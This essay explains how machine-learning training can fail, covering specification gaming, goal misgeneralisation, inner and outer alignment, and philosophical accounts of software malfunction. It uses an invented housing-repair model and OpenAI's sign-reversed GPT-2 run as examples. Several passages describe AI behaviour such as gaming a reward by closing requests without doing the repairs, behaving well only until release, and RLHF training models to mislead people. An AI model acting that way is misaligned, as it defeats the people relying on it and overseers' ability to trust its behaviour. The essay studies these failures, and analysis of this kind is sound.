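# When a training process fails to produce the intended behaviour: what counts as a malfunction

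## How a model is trained, and where the designers' intentions enter

Machine learning is a way of building software without writing its rules by hand. Engineers write a program containing a very large number of adjustable values, called parameters. An automatic procedure then changes the parameters until the program's outputs on a set of examples score well. The result is a trained model. With today's large models, nobody can reliably predict from the parameters what the model will do in a new situation.

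That can create a puzzle that seldom arises with ordinary software. Suppose a housing association trains a model to read residents' fault reports and decide what happens next, usually by booking a plumber or an electrician. The code has no bugs. The score rose throughout training and levelled off near its maximum, and the model did just as well on messages the engineers had held back for testing. In its first month of use, the model sends tradespeople to 200 flats whose owners are responsible for their own repairs.

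One engineer says training worked because the model is excellent at everything training measured, while a colleague says it failed because nobody at the association wanted this result. Both have read the same logs and agree on the facts in them, but they are judging the training by different standards. To understand what standards are available, we need to know what happens in a training run and who makes which decisions.

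### A training run, step by step

Training begins with behaviour that somebody has in mind. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026) describes this stage in terms borrowed from safety engineering. *Specification* means defining the desired behaviour, and *validation* means checking that this definition meets the needs of the user, the developer or society. *Verification* comes after the system is built, and means checking that it meets its specification. Some developers of advanced AI models now publish their specifications, sometimes called "constitutions". These documents are written in prose, but the procedure that adjusts the model's parameters requires a number.

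The designers write an *objective*, a quantity for training to increase or decrease. A *loss* is an objective that measures error, so training decreases it. In supervised learning, the simplest arrangement, every example comes with the right answer, and the loss compares the model's output with it. If the right answer to a message is "book a plumber" and the model gives that answer probability *p*, a common choice of loss is −ln *p*. The loss is about 0.11 when *p* is 0.9 and about 2.30 when *p* is 0.1, so a confident mistake produces a large loss.

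A *reward* is a measure of success, and training adjusts the model to increase it. Designers tend to use rewards when they can judge an outcome but cannot supply the right answer for every step, as in a long game. In *reinforcement learning*, the model acts and receives a reward, and the algorithm makes well-rewarded actions more likely. The model's *policy* is the rule it uses to pick an action in each situation.

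The designers also choose what to apply the objective to, either a dataset or an environment for the model to act in. This choice determines the *training distribution*, which is the range of situations that training covers and how often each one comes up. It reflects the designers' intentions just as the objective does, though it is easier to overlook. For example, the housing association's reward might subtract a point for every visit to a flat where the owner pays for repairs. If no such owner writes in during training, that part of the rule has no effect on the model's parameters.

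The adjusting itself is the work of *gradient descent*. Write θ for the full list of parameters and L(θ) for the average loss on a batch of examples. One step of the procedure is then

θ_new = θ_old − η ∇L(θ_old)

Here ∇L is the gradient, which gives how fast the loss would rise if each parameter increased slightly, and η is a small step size. Each update moves every parameter slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, and the computer repeats this on batch after batch. Many reinforcement learning methods use the same update with an estimated gradient of the reward and the sign reversed. No human judgement enters at this step, and the only information it uses about what the designers wanted is in the objective and the data.

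For a general-purpose language model, developers go through this cycle several times with different objectives. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), to which over 100 experts contributed, divides the process into pre-training and post-training. Pre-training takes weeks or months and exposes the model to billions or trillions of examples. For text, the usual objective is to predict what comes next. This produces a base model that has broad knowledge but isn't specialised for any task. Post-training then adapts the base model for use. In *supervised fine-tuning*, developers train it further on a specific dataset, such as good answers to the kinds of question it will receive. The other main method is reinforcement learning. When a program can check the output, as with much mathematics and code, the result of the check can serve as the reward.

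Helpfulness and tone cannot be checked this way, and people cannot rate every output of a long training run, so a second model usually rates outputs in their place. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022), a paper from the AI company DeepMind, describes this arrangement for an imagined coding assistant. Programmers compare pairs of changes to a codebase and say which is better in each. Their choices are used to train a *reward model*, which predicts a score for any proposed change, and reinforcement learning then tunes the assistant to score highly. The objective is now two steps removed from the designers' wishes, because the programmers' choices only approximate what the designers want and the reward model only approximates those choices.

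According to Bengio and colleagues, developers typically alternate between post-training techniques and tests until the results show that the model meets the desired specifications. Different settings, random starting points and stopping times produce different candidate models, and somebody decides which one to release. The designers' intentions enter again at this stage, as a filter on finished models, but a model that passes the tests reaches users even if it does not behave as the designers intended.

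Before release, developers combine the model with other software, such as a chat interface and filters for harmful content. The situations the model meets after release make up the *deployment distribution*. This can differ from the training distribution because the users are different, the world has changed, or the model's own actions have changed its surroundings. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evaluation gap", meaning that performance in tests before deployment does not reliably predict how a system performs in real use. The association's held-back messages had this weakness because they came from the same year's post as the training messages. Testing on them could confirm little more than that the model had learned from that year's post.

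### Three objectives and the gaps between them

In arguments about training, "the objective" can mean three things, which Shah and colleagues distinguish using a scheme from earlier work by Ortega and colleagues. The *ideal objective* ("wishes") is the hypothetical objective that describes the good behaviour the designers have in mind. The *design objective* ("blueprint") is the one they use to build the system, their attempt to put those wishes into a form that a computer can apply. The *revealed objective* ("behaviour") is whatever objective best describes what the system does.

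In the housing case, the ideal objective is that whoever is responsible for a fault repairs it. Suppose that the association rewarded an early version of the model with one point for each repair request closed within seven days. This target looks sensible, and the staff may well have judged their own work by it for years. But the model has permission to close requests, and the quickest way to do so is to skip the repair. A policy that sends the resident a courteous note and marks the job as finished collects nearly every point while leaving the faults unrepaired. The design objective therefore differs from the ideal one. The revealed objective still matches the design objective, because the model does what the reward was given for, which is closing requests.

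The association notices and replaces the rule. An inspector now looks into every case in the training data, and the model gains one point for a right decision and loses one for a wrong decision. The new rule matches what the association intends. It also covers leaseholders, who own their flats and pay for repairs inside them. When a leaseholder asks for such a repair, the right decision is to tell them that they have to pay for it. Every message includes a line stating whether the sender is a tenant or a leaseholder. But all 1,000 training messages come from tenants, whose repairs are the association's job, so at least two policies fit the training data perfectly.

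| Policy | Score on 1,000 training messages, all from tenants | Score on 1,000 messages in the first month, 200 from leaseholders |
|---|---|---|
| Book a visit if the association is responsible | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Book a visit for every fault | 1,000 | 600 |

The 600 is 800 correct visits minus 200 wrong ones. The two rows can't be told apart from the training log, so a chart of the training score would look equally good whichever policy the run had produced. This time the design objective matches the ideal one, but the revealed objective differs from both.

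Shah and colleagues describe training as selecting a function *f* with parameters θ according to its score *s* on the training data. Training can go wrong when two settings of the parameters, θ₁ and θ₂, both score well on the training data but behave differently on later data. Which one a training run produces depends on random effects, such as the parameters' starting values, and on the procedure's *inductive bias*, meaning its tendency to arrive at some solutions rather than others that fit the training data equally well. The designers do not choose between θ₁ and θ₂, and may not know that both are possible.

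Under the paper's definition, a model's behaviour is consistent with a goal in a given setting if one can view that behaviour as performing the corresponding task well. The model need not represent the goal internally or want to reach it. There may therefore be more than one revealed objective. In the training setting, the policy that always books a visit is consistent with both goals in the table, and only the leaseholders' messages rule one of them out.

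Casper and Mindermann report a similar focus on behaviour in the wider field. A common definition of *alignment* is that an AI's goals, values and behaviours match what its makers intended. Scientists still largely don't understand what coherent goals, if any, today's systems have, and much current research therefore falls back on the plainer definition of "ensuring that AI behaves as intended".

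### The names of the failures

*Specification gaming* is behaviour that scores well on the objective but is not what the designers intended. The model that closes repair requests without repairing anything is an example.

*Goal misgeneralisation* occurs when a model that received correct feedback in training competently pursues an unintended goal in new situations. The model that books a visit for every fault is one example. Another is an often-cited game-playing agent that ran to where a coin had always been during training and ignored the coin.

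Researchers often call a fault in the objective *outer misalignment* and a fault in what the model learned from it *inner misalignment*. In the three-part scheme, outer misalignment is a mismatch between the ideal and design objectives, and inner misalignment is a mismatch between the design and revealed objectives. Researchers dispute whether real failures fit neatly into these two categories.

Shah and colleagues count a failure as goal misgeneralisation only if the model is capable of doing what the designers wanted in the new situation. Their provisional test of capability is whether a little further tuning would get the model to do the task well, compared with learning it from scratch. The housing model plausibly passes, since it can read the line that says "leaseholder". If the messages had no such line, the model could not have identified whom to refuse, and the failure would be one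 of capability. A model that produced gibberish in response to leaseholders' messages would also have generalised badly, but not towards any goal.

Official wording differs slightly. Bengio and colleagues use "goal misspecification" for cases where the objective is an imperfect proxy for the developer's intended goal, and "reward hacking" for unintended shortcuts that score well in training or evaluation without fulfilling that goal. Their glossary defines misspecification as a failure mode "in AI development" and goal misgeneralisation as "a training failure". Taken literally, these definitions would support the housing association's second engineer about the leaseholders and leave open whether the model that closed requests was a training failure at all. A glossary's wording is probably not enough to settle this. Gradient descent worked equally well in both versions of the housing model,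 and both times it produced something nobody wanted.

We can stipulate the feedback in an invented case, but it is harder to establish in a real one, as Shah and colleagues found with InstructGPT. OpenAI fine-tuned this language model from human preferences to be helpful, truthful and harmless. When a user asked how to steal from a grocery store without getting caught, the model gave detailed advice. The fine-tuning may have contained few harmful questions, so that "give an informative answer" fitted the feedback as well as the intended goal did. The advice would then be a possible case of goal misgeneralisation. But the people who labelled the training data were instructed to put helpfulness above truthfulness and harmlessness, and they may well have preferred an answer like this one. If so, the feedback itself favoured the bad answer, and the failure was not goal misgeneralisation. One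 of InstructGPT's creators guessed that labellers had probably disagreed about such answers, which would make the reward noisy, and Shah and colleagues leave the case unclassified.

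## What a malfunction is, and the clear case of faulty code

The housing association's two engineers could argue indefinitely about whether training malfunctioned, because "malfunction" has no definite meaning until someone says what the thing is supposed to do. A telephone that makes a poor doorstop is not a defective doorstop, since nobody made it to hold doors open. Floridi, Fresco and Primiero (2015), who use this example in *On malfunctioning software*, take the standard for a human-made object from its specification (what the object is for) and its design (how it should do that). Hearts have functions too, but their standard comes from natural selection.

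The paper reaches the surprising conclusion that ordinary software hardly ever malfunctions. If the same argument held for trained models, every complaint like the second engineer's would really be a complaint about the designers.

### Dysfunction and misfunction

An object *dysfunctions* when it does not, or cannot, do what it should. A starter motor with a few missing teeth usually starts the car but sometimes fails, so it is less reliable than it should be. A cracked windscreen wiper works every time but leaves streaks, so it is less effective. An object *misfunctions* when it does its job but also causes some unwanted effect. For example, one model of film camera took good pictures but could overheat and burn the person holding it.

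Floridi and colleagues treat "without burning anyone" as a constraint on how a camera does its job, rather than as part of the job. If it were part of the job, the overheating would be a dysfunction, but they argue that the list of harms a camera ought not to cause is endless and that a function which included them all would be unusable. Designers of machine learning systems have many wishes of this kind, and an objective can include only the ones somebody thought to write down.

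The definition of dysfunction also depends on the distinction between a *type*, such as a model of camera, and a *token*, which is one particular camera. A token dysfunctions if it is less reliable or effective than one can justifiably expect for tokens of its type. So a cheap dart gun that often misses is not dysfunctional if other cheap dart guns miss as often.

When every token has the same problem, the fault lies in the design. One manufacturer sold gas ovens without an adequate heat shield, and they scorched the floors beneath them even though no part had broken. Floridi and colleagues classify this as a misfunction of the type. This requires that the type's tokens typically cause the side effect, that the side effect gives people a reason not to use them, and that a comparable type could do the same job without it. They did not count exhaust fumes as a malfunction of petrol cars because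 they saw no comparable type that could do the same job without them. They added that the verdict might change as cleaner cars became available at a similar price, so a standard for malfunction can depend partly on what engineers know how to build.

### The argument that software cannot dysfunction

A token of a program is a particular installed copy. All copies contain the same instructions, so none can do its job worse than the others unless the hardware is at fault. A copy therefore cannot dysfunction. The program as a type cannot dysfunction either, because a dysfunction is a shortfall from what the type normally delivers. If every copy performs poorly, the designers made a mistake.

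Floridi and colleagues accept an odd consequence of this. If a programmer means to multiply x and y but types x + y, they hold that the program should, strictly speaking, be judged as one that adds, and it adds correctly. They treat a real case from 2008 the same way. An update to the online game *EVE Online* used a file called boot.ini, the same name as a file the operating system needed to start up, and several thousand computers would not start. Every copy of the update had the same flaw, so there was no normal copy to compare it with, and they attribute the error to the engineers.

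They do allow that a software type can misfunction in a loose sense. If one word processor restarts whenever a user indents text in a right-to-left language, and a comparable one does not, we have grounds for calling the restart a misfunction. But they trace this to a design error too.

Two of the three, Fresco and Primiero, had already argued for a broader vocabulary in *Miscomputation* (2013), where malfunction, as philosophers of technology use the word, is only one type of computing error. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Philosophy of Computer Science* sets out their taxonomy, and the table adds examples from training.

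| Kind of error | What goes wrong | An example in training |
|---|---|---|
| Mistake (conceptual error) | The requirements contradict one another | A reward rule requires every reply to list all the options and to stay under ten words |
| Failure (material error) | The program does not satisfy its specification | The designers specify a penalty for wrong answers and the code adds a bonus |
| Slip | The program text breaks the rules of the programming language | The code uses a variable before giving it a value |
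| Operational malfunction (performable error) | The hardware breaks | A faulty memory chip corrupts some of the parameters |

Alan Turing had made a simpler distinction in 1950. An *error of functioning* occurs when a machine does not carry out its instructions, and an *error of conclusion* when it carries them out but doing so does not accomplish the task. The housing model that closed requests without repairing anything is an example of an error of conclusion, since the program met a specification that did not express what the association needed. On a narrower view, this is not a computing error, because a machine that faithfully runs a bad program has computed correctly and only its programmer has made a mistake.

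In *Can't Software Malfunction?*, De Haas and Houkes (2025) object to two presuppositions of the argument that all software failures are either hardware faults or design errors. The first, *self-containedness*, is that software is a single, self-contained unit. The second, *complete control*, is that the engineer uses this unit to determine everything the machine does. If both were true, any bad behaviour on sound hardware would be the engineer's doing.

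De Haas and Houkes argue that neither is tenable today. Software has become too complex for any technique to find every fault reliably, and many people and intermediate processes are involved in creating and running it. Performance can therefore worsen without a hardware failure or a design error. In a short summary also titled *Can't software malfunction?*, De Haas (2025) adds that there is generally no single clear answer to what failed, why, or who could have anticipated it.

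### Complete control and a policy nobody wrote

An ordinary program consists of instructions that somebody chose. In the leaseholders' case, however, no line of code specified that the model should book a visit for every fault, and training happened to produce that policy.

A defender of complete control can answer that the engineers still control the model's behaviour indirectly. They chose the data, the objective, the optimiser and even the random seed, the number that fixes the parameters' starting values and the order of the examples. If they repeated the run under exactly the same conditions, they should get the same model. Its behaviour therefore follows from their choices.

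This is a fair point about the leaseholders, since anyone at the association could have noticed that all 1,000 messages came from tenants. But determining an outcome is different from controlling it. Someone who throws a die determines which number comes up, but we wouldn't say they control it. Similarly, when engineers choose seed 17 over seed 18, it isn't because they know what policy it will produce.

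Chance affects real training runs. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) at OpenAI used people's preferences to tune GPT-2, an early language model. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, they report that models trained with the same settings but different seeds sometimes moved quite different distances from the original model. One model trained to write descriptive prose performed poorly, which they attributed to randomness in reinforcement learning. They left error bars off one set of results because they had no estimate of the largest source of variation, the difference between training runs.

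The distinction between types and tokens applies better to training than to a word processor. The training procedure is the type and each run is a token, and runs of the same procedure can differ in quality even when the hardware works and nobody has changed the design. A run can therefore dysfunction in the sense that Floridi and colleagues thought impossible for a copy of a program.

Suppose the association adds some leaseholders to its training data and runs the new procedure 20 times. If 19 models learn to refuse leaseholders' requests and one does not, that one came from a dysfunctional run. If all 20 book the visits, the procedure is at fault. With only one run, the association could not tell these cases apart. However, repeating runs can be expensive, as Ziegler and colleagues note about running several seeds when people have to supply the feedback.

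The original argument becomes more convincing once a training run is over. If the association installs the finished model in ten offices, all ten copies have identical parameters, so none is a worse specimen than the others.

Training is also hard to describe as self-contained. In some of the OpenAI experiments, paid workers compared the model's outputs while training was in progress, and their answers went into the reward model. Lapses in the quality of their work often became apparent only after the run had ended, or well after. The results of these runs therefore depended on what people outside the company did during training, as well as on the code.

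### Four standards for judging a run

Floridi and colleagues recommend asking separate questions at separate levels, such as whether an algorithm satisfies its specification and whether the specification fulfils the designer's intention. Training calls for further questions, because an optimiser and a limited set of examples stand between the specification and the finished model's behaviour. That gives four standards:

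- The *standard of execution* asks whether the run carried out the procedure as designed.
- The *standard of optimisation* asks whether the trained model scores near the best achievable on the objective. The objective here is the quantity that the code actually computes, whether or not it is the one the designers meant to use.
- The *standard of generalisation* asks whether what the model learned carries over to situations not seen in training.
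- The *standard of intention* asks whether the trained model behaves as its designers intended.

A run can pass some of these and fail others, as variations on the housing model show.

| Run | Execution | Optimisation | Generalisation | Intention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The reward is for closing requests, and the model closes them without a repair | Pass | Pass | Pass | Fail |
| All training messages come from tenants, and the model books a visit for every fault | Pass | Pass | Fail | Fail |
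| The plan allows one hour of training, after which the model still confuses leaks with power cuts | Pass | Fail | Pass | Fail |
| A bug leaves the messages in date order when the plan was to shuffle them, but the model handles every case correctly | Fail | Pass | Pass | Pass |

The model trained for one hour passes on generalisation only because it does as badly on new messages as on old ones. In the last row, the run departed from the design but still gave the association exactly the model it wanted. An engineer would be right to report the bug, even though residents would have no reason to complain about the model.

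The standards also make the engineers' original disagreement easier to state. The one who said training had worked was judging by optimisation, and the colleague was judging by intention, so they could both be right. Neither had reason to question the execution of the run. Execution is usually the least controversial of the four standards because judging it only requires comparing what the code did with the plan, without deciding what behaviour would have been good.

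### The reversed sign

Ziegler and colleagues give an unusually clear example of a run that failed in execution. They wanted GPT-2 to continue book passages in a positive, happy way. Labellers read an excerpt with four possible continuations and picked the best, and the researchers trained a reward model on these choices.

High scores alone would not have been enough, because some strings of nonsense also score well. In samples from a run without any safeguard, the text broke down into fragments such as "easily easily easily". The researchers therefore subtracted a penalty for moving away from the original model. For an excerpt x and a continuation y, the full reward was

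R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β log [π(y|x) / ρ(y|x)]

Here r is the reward model's score, π(y|x) is the probability that the model in training assigns to the continuation, and ρ(y|x) is the probability that the original GPT-2 assigns to it. The penalty grows as π(y|x) rises relative to ρ(y|x), and β sets its strength. The average of the logarithm over the outputs of the model in training is the *KL divergence*, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another.

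Then somebody reorganised the code and introduced a bug that reversed the sign of the reward. Ziegler and colleagues say that reversing the reward would usually produce incoherent text, but the same bug also reversed the sign of the penalty. They do not print the faulty line, but their account fits simple arithmetic if "the reward" means the whole of R.

Reversing the sign of R gives −r + β log(π/ρ). The penalty becomes a bonus for unlikely text, so training would drive the model towards gibberish. If the penalty inside R has also changed sign, the two reversals cancel for that term, and the result is −r − β log(π/ρ). Training then still penalises the model for straying from normal English, but rewards the lowest-scoring continuations.

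In the ideal policy that Ziegler and colleagues give for the correct reward, a continuation's probability is proportional to ρ·exp(r/β). With the double reversal, it is proportional to ρ·exp(−r/β). The table applies both formulas to invented figures for four continuations, with β = 1, to show what each version favours.

| Continuation | Probability in the original model | Score r | Probability after training as designed | Probability after training with both signs reversed |
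|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheerful | 50% | 2 | 88% | 1.5% |
| Neutral | 49% | 0 | 12% | 11% |
| Sexually explicit | 1% | −6 | 0.0006% | 88% |
| Gibberish | one in a trillion | 0 | almost zero | almost zero |

The gibberish appears in neither result because the original model almost never produced it. If only the overall sign had changed, training would have favoured the gibberish, because it has the highest −r − log ρ, at about 28 compared with 11 for the explicit text.

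Sexually explicit text had the lowest score because labellers were told to treat it as strongly negative even if its attitude was positive. With the sign reversed, the model quickly learned to write nothing else, however innocent the opening passage. The researchers were asleep at the time and found out only after training had finished. They suggest that letting any labeller halt the run could have prevented this, much as Toyota's Andon cord lets workers stop a production line when they see a problem.

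The optimiser worked correctly. It adjusted the parameters to increase the objective it was given, and Ziegler and colleagues describe the result as "maximally bad output". The run plausibly passes on generalisation too, since the behaviour appeared whatever text the model started from. It failed on execution because the code did not compute the reward the researchers had designed, and on intention because the model wrote text they did not want.

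The labellers' careful work also made the bug's effects worse. They had helped to build a reward model that was good at detecting what people least wanted to read, and the reversed sign trained the language model to produce it. A bug that scrambled the parameters at random would have led to nonsense instead. The more accurate a reward model is at the low end of its range, the worse the consequences of reversing the sign.

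In Fresco and Primiero's taxonomy this is a material error. The researchers had a design for the reward separate from the code, and the code did not match it, so the stricter reasoning about x + y seems a poor way to describe a training run. By that reasoning, the program correctly rewarded unpleasant writing because its code specified that.

### When people disagree about the design

It is harder to judge whether training was carried out as planned when the plan is unclear. A paper at ICLR 2025, a machine learning conference, reported that reinforcement learning from human feedback could unintentionally train language models to mislead people. A review on the forum LessWrong, *Is the evidence in "Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF" valid?*, attributes much of this result to "major bugs" in the training setup. After correcting the problems in one experiment, the reviewers found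 no evidence for the paper's claims. They do not dispute that training on human feedback creates incentives to mislead.

The review complains in part that the reward models lacked enough information to learn the desired behaviour. The original researchers replied that this was intrinsic to their experiment, because real human evaluators also see shortened texts and have limited information. If that was the plan, the run followed it, and the disagreement is about whether the plan was realistic. Reading the code cannot settle the dispute, since both sides agree about what the code does. A description of the procedure written before the run would help show what was planned.

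Even a written description can contain mistakes. Ziegler and colleagues print the reward model's loss as the expected logarithm of the probability given to the labeller's choice, without the minus sign it needs. Minimising this loss as printed would train the reward model to prefer the continuations that labellers had rejected. The researchers' code presumably had the right sign, because labellers preferred the tuned model's happy continuations to the original model's in 88% of comparisons. To judge execution, we therefore have to compare the code with the procedure its designers meant. A published formula is good but fallible evidence of that procedure.

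### How engineers find errors in training code

The quickest check is a *unit test*, which runs one small part of a program on an input whose correct output is known. For the happy-writing reward, one test could hold the penalty fixed, raise the score r, and check that R goes up. Another could hold r fixed, raise the probability ratio, and check that R goes down. Each term needs its own test because, if the bug produced −r − β log(π/ρ), as the arithmetic suggests, the penalty test would have passed and only the score test would have failed.

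Unit tests can miss errors in how parts fit together. One programmer may write a function that returns a loss, where low numbers are good, and another may write an optimiser that maximises a reward, where high numbers are good. Each part passes its own tests, but together they train the model to increase the loss.

A *known-answer run* tests the whole system on a problem whose solution can be found by other means. Ziegler and colleagues set one up for their method, though their purpose was to study how well it worked. They replaced the human labellers with a program, trained on Amazon reviews, that rated how positive a text was. Because they knew this reward exactly, they could estimate the best score any policy could reach at a given distance from the original model. Their trained models fell significantly short of that score after two million practice continuations, but further training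 closed most of the gap. With the reversed code, the rating would have dropped below its starting value, which would have clearly distinguished the fault from slow progress.

*Learning to live with errors*, a history of programming errors, opens with a remark by Charles Babbage about his Analytical Engine, a mechanical computer that was to take its instructions from punched cards. Babbage thought that if three or four simple cases came out right, an error among the cards was scarcely possible. Computer scientists now tend to agree with Edsger Dijkstra, whom the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes as saying that testing can show the presence of bugs but never their absence. A test result can also go out of date when the code changes. The reversed sign was introduced when somebody reorganised existing code, so a successful run the week before would not have ruled it out.

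Engineers can also read what the model produces during training. At OpenAI, one look at the samples would have revealed the fault once the model had begun to write only explicit text. Rare faults are harder to find this way. If a bug affects one output in 1,000, someone who reads 100 outputs has about a 10% chance of seeing it, and would have to read roughly 3,000 for a 95% chance. The reversed sign was dangerous partly because the system kept running. OpenAI's account of the project, *Fine-tuning GPT-2 from human preferences* (2019), warns that a bug in any component "would break the whole system".

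A chart of the loss or reward does little to reveal this sort of error, because it normally plots the number the optimiser is working on. Ziegler and colleagues scaled their reward model so that its scores averaged zero on the original model's text. The plotted reward would therefore start near zero and climb in both a correct run and a reversed one. A separate chart of r, recorded before the signs changed, would have shown a steep fall in the reversed run.

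Even that chart would not show an error made earlier in the process. Suppose the software had recorded each labeller's favourite continuation as their least favourite. The reward model would learn the wrong preferences, and its loss would fall as it got better at predicting them. Reinforcement learning would then raise r, with every sign in the code correct. All the charts would look normal, and someone would have to read the model's text to find out what it had learned.

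## Whether training reached its objective

Even after engineers have tested the sign of every term in the reward, read plenty of the model's output, and found that the run followed the plan, they can still ask how well training achieved the objective the plan set. To apply this standard of optimisation, they need some idea of how close to the best possible score a working optimiser should get.

### What an optimiser promises

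Gradient descent guarantees only that each update lowers the loss until the gradient reaches zero, provided the step is small enough and the gradient is computed on all the training data. Training on batches weakens this guarantee, because an update that lowers the loss on one batch can raise it on another. When the gradient is zero, no tiny change to the parameters will noticeably lower the loss, but a very different set of parameters might still do so. The procedure also takes no account of situations outside the training data.

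Many people assume that a trained model is a best possible solution to the learning problem, judged on all the situations it will meet after release. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) calls this the *Objective Satisfaction Assumption*. It argues that the assumption almost never holds, and uses a standard decomposition from statistics to explain why.

Write L(f) for the average loss of a model f over the deployment distribution. The decomposition compares four models:

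- f_best has the lowest L of any function at all.
- f_class has the lowest L among the functions that the chosen kind of model can represent.
- f_data has the lowest loss on the training data among those same functions.
- f_run is the model that the training run produces.

The distance between the last model and the first is then a sum of three parts:

L(f_run) − L(f_best) = [L(f_class) − L(f_best)] + [L(f_data) − L(f_class)] + [L(f_run) − L(f_data)]

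The first bracket is the *approximation error*, which comes from the limits of the kind of model. The second is the *estimation error*, which comes from learning from a sample. The third is the *optimisation error*, which comes from failing to find the best parameters for that sample.

The housing association wants to predict how long each repair will take. Half of all jobs are leaks, which take 2 hours, and half are boilers, which take 6. To keep the arithmetic easy, the engineers choose a model with one parameter, which gives the same prediction for every job. The loss is the squared error. They train the model on three leaks and one boiler, and the plan allows two gradient descent updates with a step size of 0.25.

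| Predictor | Prediction in hours | Loss on the training data | Loss in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| f_best | 2 for a leak, 6 for a boiler | 0 | 0 |
| f_class | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| f_data | 3 | 3 | 5 |
| f_run, starting from 1 | 2.5 | 3.25 | 6.25 |
| f_run, starting from 5 | 3.5 | 3.25 | 4.25 |

For the run that starts from 1, the approximation error is 4, the estimation error is 1 and the optimisation error is 1.25, which add up to the loss of 6.25. The run that starts from 5 misses the best training loss by the same amount, but its optimisation error in use is −0.75. It stopped before reaching 3, on the side nearer to 4, so it does better on real jobs than a fully optimised model would.

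Maier and colleagues mark all three errors as zero or more. The first two are so by definition, but the third is guaranteed to be zero or more only when measured on the training data. This matters in practice because engineers often stop training early to get a model that does better on new data.

### Which of the three errors is a malfunction

The approximation error is the largest error in the example, and no optimiser could have reduced it, because the engineers chose a model that cannot distinguish a leak from a boiler. That choice may have been poor design, but it was not a fault in the training run. The estimation error comes from having three leaks in a sample of four jobs, and the optimiser used those four jobs correctly.

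Only the optimisation error could be a malfunction of the run, and even that error followed from the plan, which allowed just two updates. In Floridi and colleagues' sense, a run dysfunctions if it leaves more optimisation error than one can justifiably expect from its procedure. If the plan allows 100 updates and nearly every run finishes with a training loss of almost exactly 3, a run that finishes at 3.25 needs an explanation. Nobody knows the lowest achievable loss for a large model, so comparing runs may be the only practical way to tell that one has fallen short.

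Maier and colleagues argue that some gap always remains. The mathematical results showing that neural networks can approximate almost any function apply only as the networks become infinitely large. Real datasets are finite and often biased, and limited computing power keeps the optimiser from reaching the minimum. The decomposition also assumes that the deployment distribution doesn't change, but a recommendation system, for example, changes the habits of the people whose behaviour it predicts.

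I think the claim is right, with the small correction about signs, but it doesn't help the engineer who says training failed. If every trained model misses its objective, then missing it cannot be what distinguishes a malfunction. An engineer would have to show that the gap was unusually large, or that it had something to do with the behaviour people were complaining about. (Maier and colleagues use the gap for a different purpose, as a step in an argument for limiting how far developers optimise flawed objectives.)

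### Wentworth's argument

John Wentworth (2020), in *"Inner Alignment Failures" Which Are Actually Outer Alignment Failures*, argues that there are only two places to look when a policy misbehaves. Let r_t be the reward at step t. The optimal policy π* is the one with the highest expected total reward on the training distribution:

π* = argmax_π E[Σ r_t]

Suppose training produces a policy that behaves badly in use. If the policy was optimal under the training objective, the objective was wrong, because a policy nobody wanted scored highest on it. If it was not optimal, the optimiser failed to find a policy that scored higher.

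The argument does not depend on what goes on inside the model. It applies to a simple reflex as well as to a model that works out it is in training and behaves well only until its release. Wentworth concludes that if the objective is right, bad behaviour can come only from imperfect optimisation.

The leaseholders' messages provide a test. Scoring is still one point either way, and leaseholders again send none of the messages in training and 200 of the 1,000 in the first month.

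| Policy | Training score | Value in the first month | What the argument blames |
|---|---|---|---|
| Books a visit only if the association is responsible | 1,000 | 1,000 | Nothing |
| Books a visit for every fault | 1,000 | 600 | The objective |
| Refuses leaseholders, but sends the wrong trade to 1 tenant in 100 | 980 | 984 | The optimiser, for a few wrong visits |
| Books a visit for every fault, and sends the wrong trade to 3 tenants in 10 | 400 | 120 | The optimiser |

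The policy that scores 980 is suboptimal in training but behaves well. An optimiser that replaced it with the policy of visiting everyone would be doing its job, gaining 20 points in training, but the association would lose 384 points in the first month. So a shortfall in training may do little harm, and removing it can make things worse.

In the last row, the optimiser did fall short, and further training could stop the model from confusing the trades. But that training might well lead to the policy in the second row, which still results in 200 unnecessary visits. The optimiser's shortfall therefore explains only some of the bad decisions.

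Requiring a policy to be exactly optimal is also a problem because, if Maier and colleagues are right, practically no trained policy is. Suppose the policy of visiting everyone also sends one tenant in 1,000 the wrong trade, so that it scores 998. On a strict reading of the argument, the optimiser is now at fault for whatever the policy does wrong, even though the leaseholders' complaint hasn't changed. A better test is whether recovering the two missing points would have forced the model to treat leaseholders correctly. It wouldn't have, because no leaseholder appears in the training data.

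Wentworth describes failures of the optimiser alone. Some gene variants bias inheritance in their own favour, and can persist even when they somewhat reduce the organism's reproductive success. Similarly, part of a trained model might exploit a weakness in the optimiser and survive although a better-scoring model was available. This would be a malfunction in a fairly ordinary sense, because the optimiser would have failed to find that model.

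### Whether the data are part of the objective

According to the argument, the objective is at fault in the second row, but the inspector's rule for awarding points was exactly what the association wanted. The argument makes sense only if "the objective" means the rule together with the messages it was applied to, which is how Wentworth uses the term. He counts an objective as right only if every system that does well in training also does well in deployment. By that standard, the association's objective was wrong even if the run produced the first row's perfect policy by luck.

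Richard Ngo, another alignment researcher, objected to this in the comments on Wentworth's post. He argued that training conditions never match the real world exactly, and designers cannot simulate every danger in advance. If every failure that follows from the difference counts against the objective, in practice almost every failure will. Another commenter gave an extreme case, in which every training input has a 0 added to it and every deployment input has a 1. A system could do well on inputs marked 0 and badly on inputs marked 1, so by this standard the objective would be wrong whatever it rewarded.

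Wentworth replied that the two sets of conditions need not be identical. Designers need a system that copes with the changes they care about, and he mentioned methods that learn cause and effect as one way to get it. That is a reasonable aim for the whole training procedure, but calling it a property of the objective encourages people to rewrite a reward that has nothing wrong with it.

Evan Hubinger, who helped introduce the terms inner and outer alignment, separates the reward rule from the data. He calls an objective outer aligned if every model that is optimal for it, given perfect optimisation and unlimited data, behaves as intended. Unlimited data includes the situations the model will meet after release.

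This definition separates the housing association's two failures. The rule that rewarded closed requests doesn't meet it, because even with unlimited data the rule would still reward a model for closing requests without a repair. The inspector's rule does meet it, because unlimited data would include leaseholders, and the model would lose a point for every unnecessary visit. Hubinger also counts a model that behaves well only during training as a failure of inner alignment, since with unlimited data it would have to misbehave somewhere and lose reward for it.

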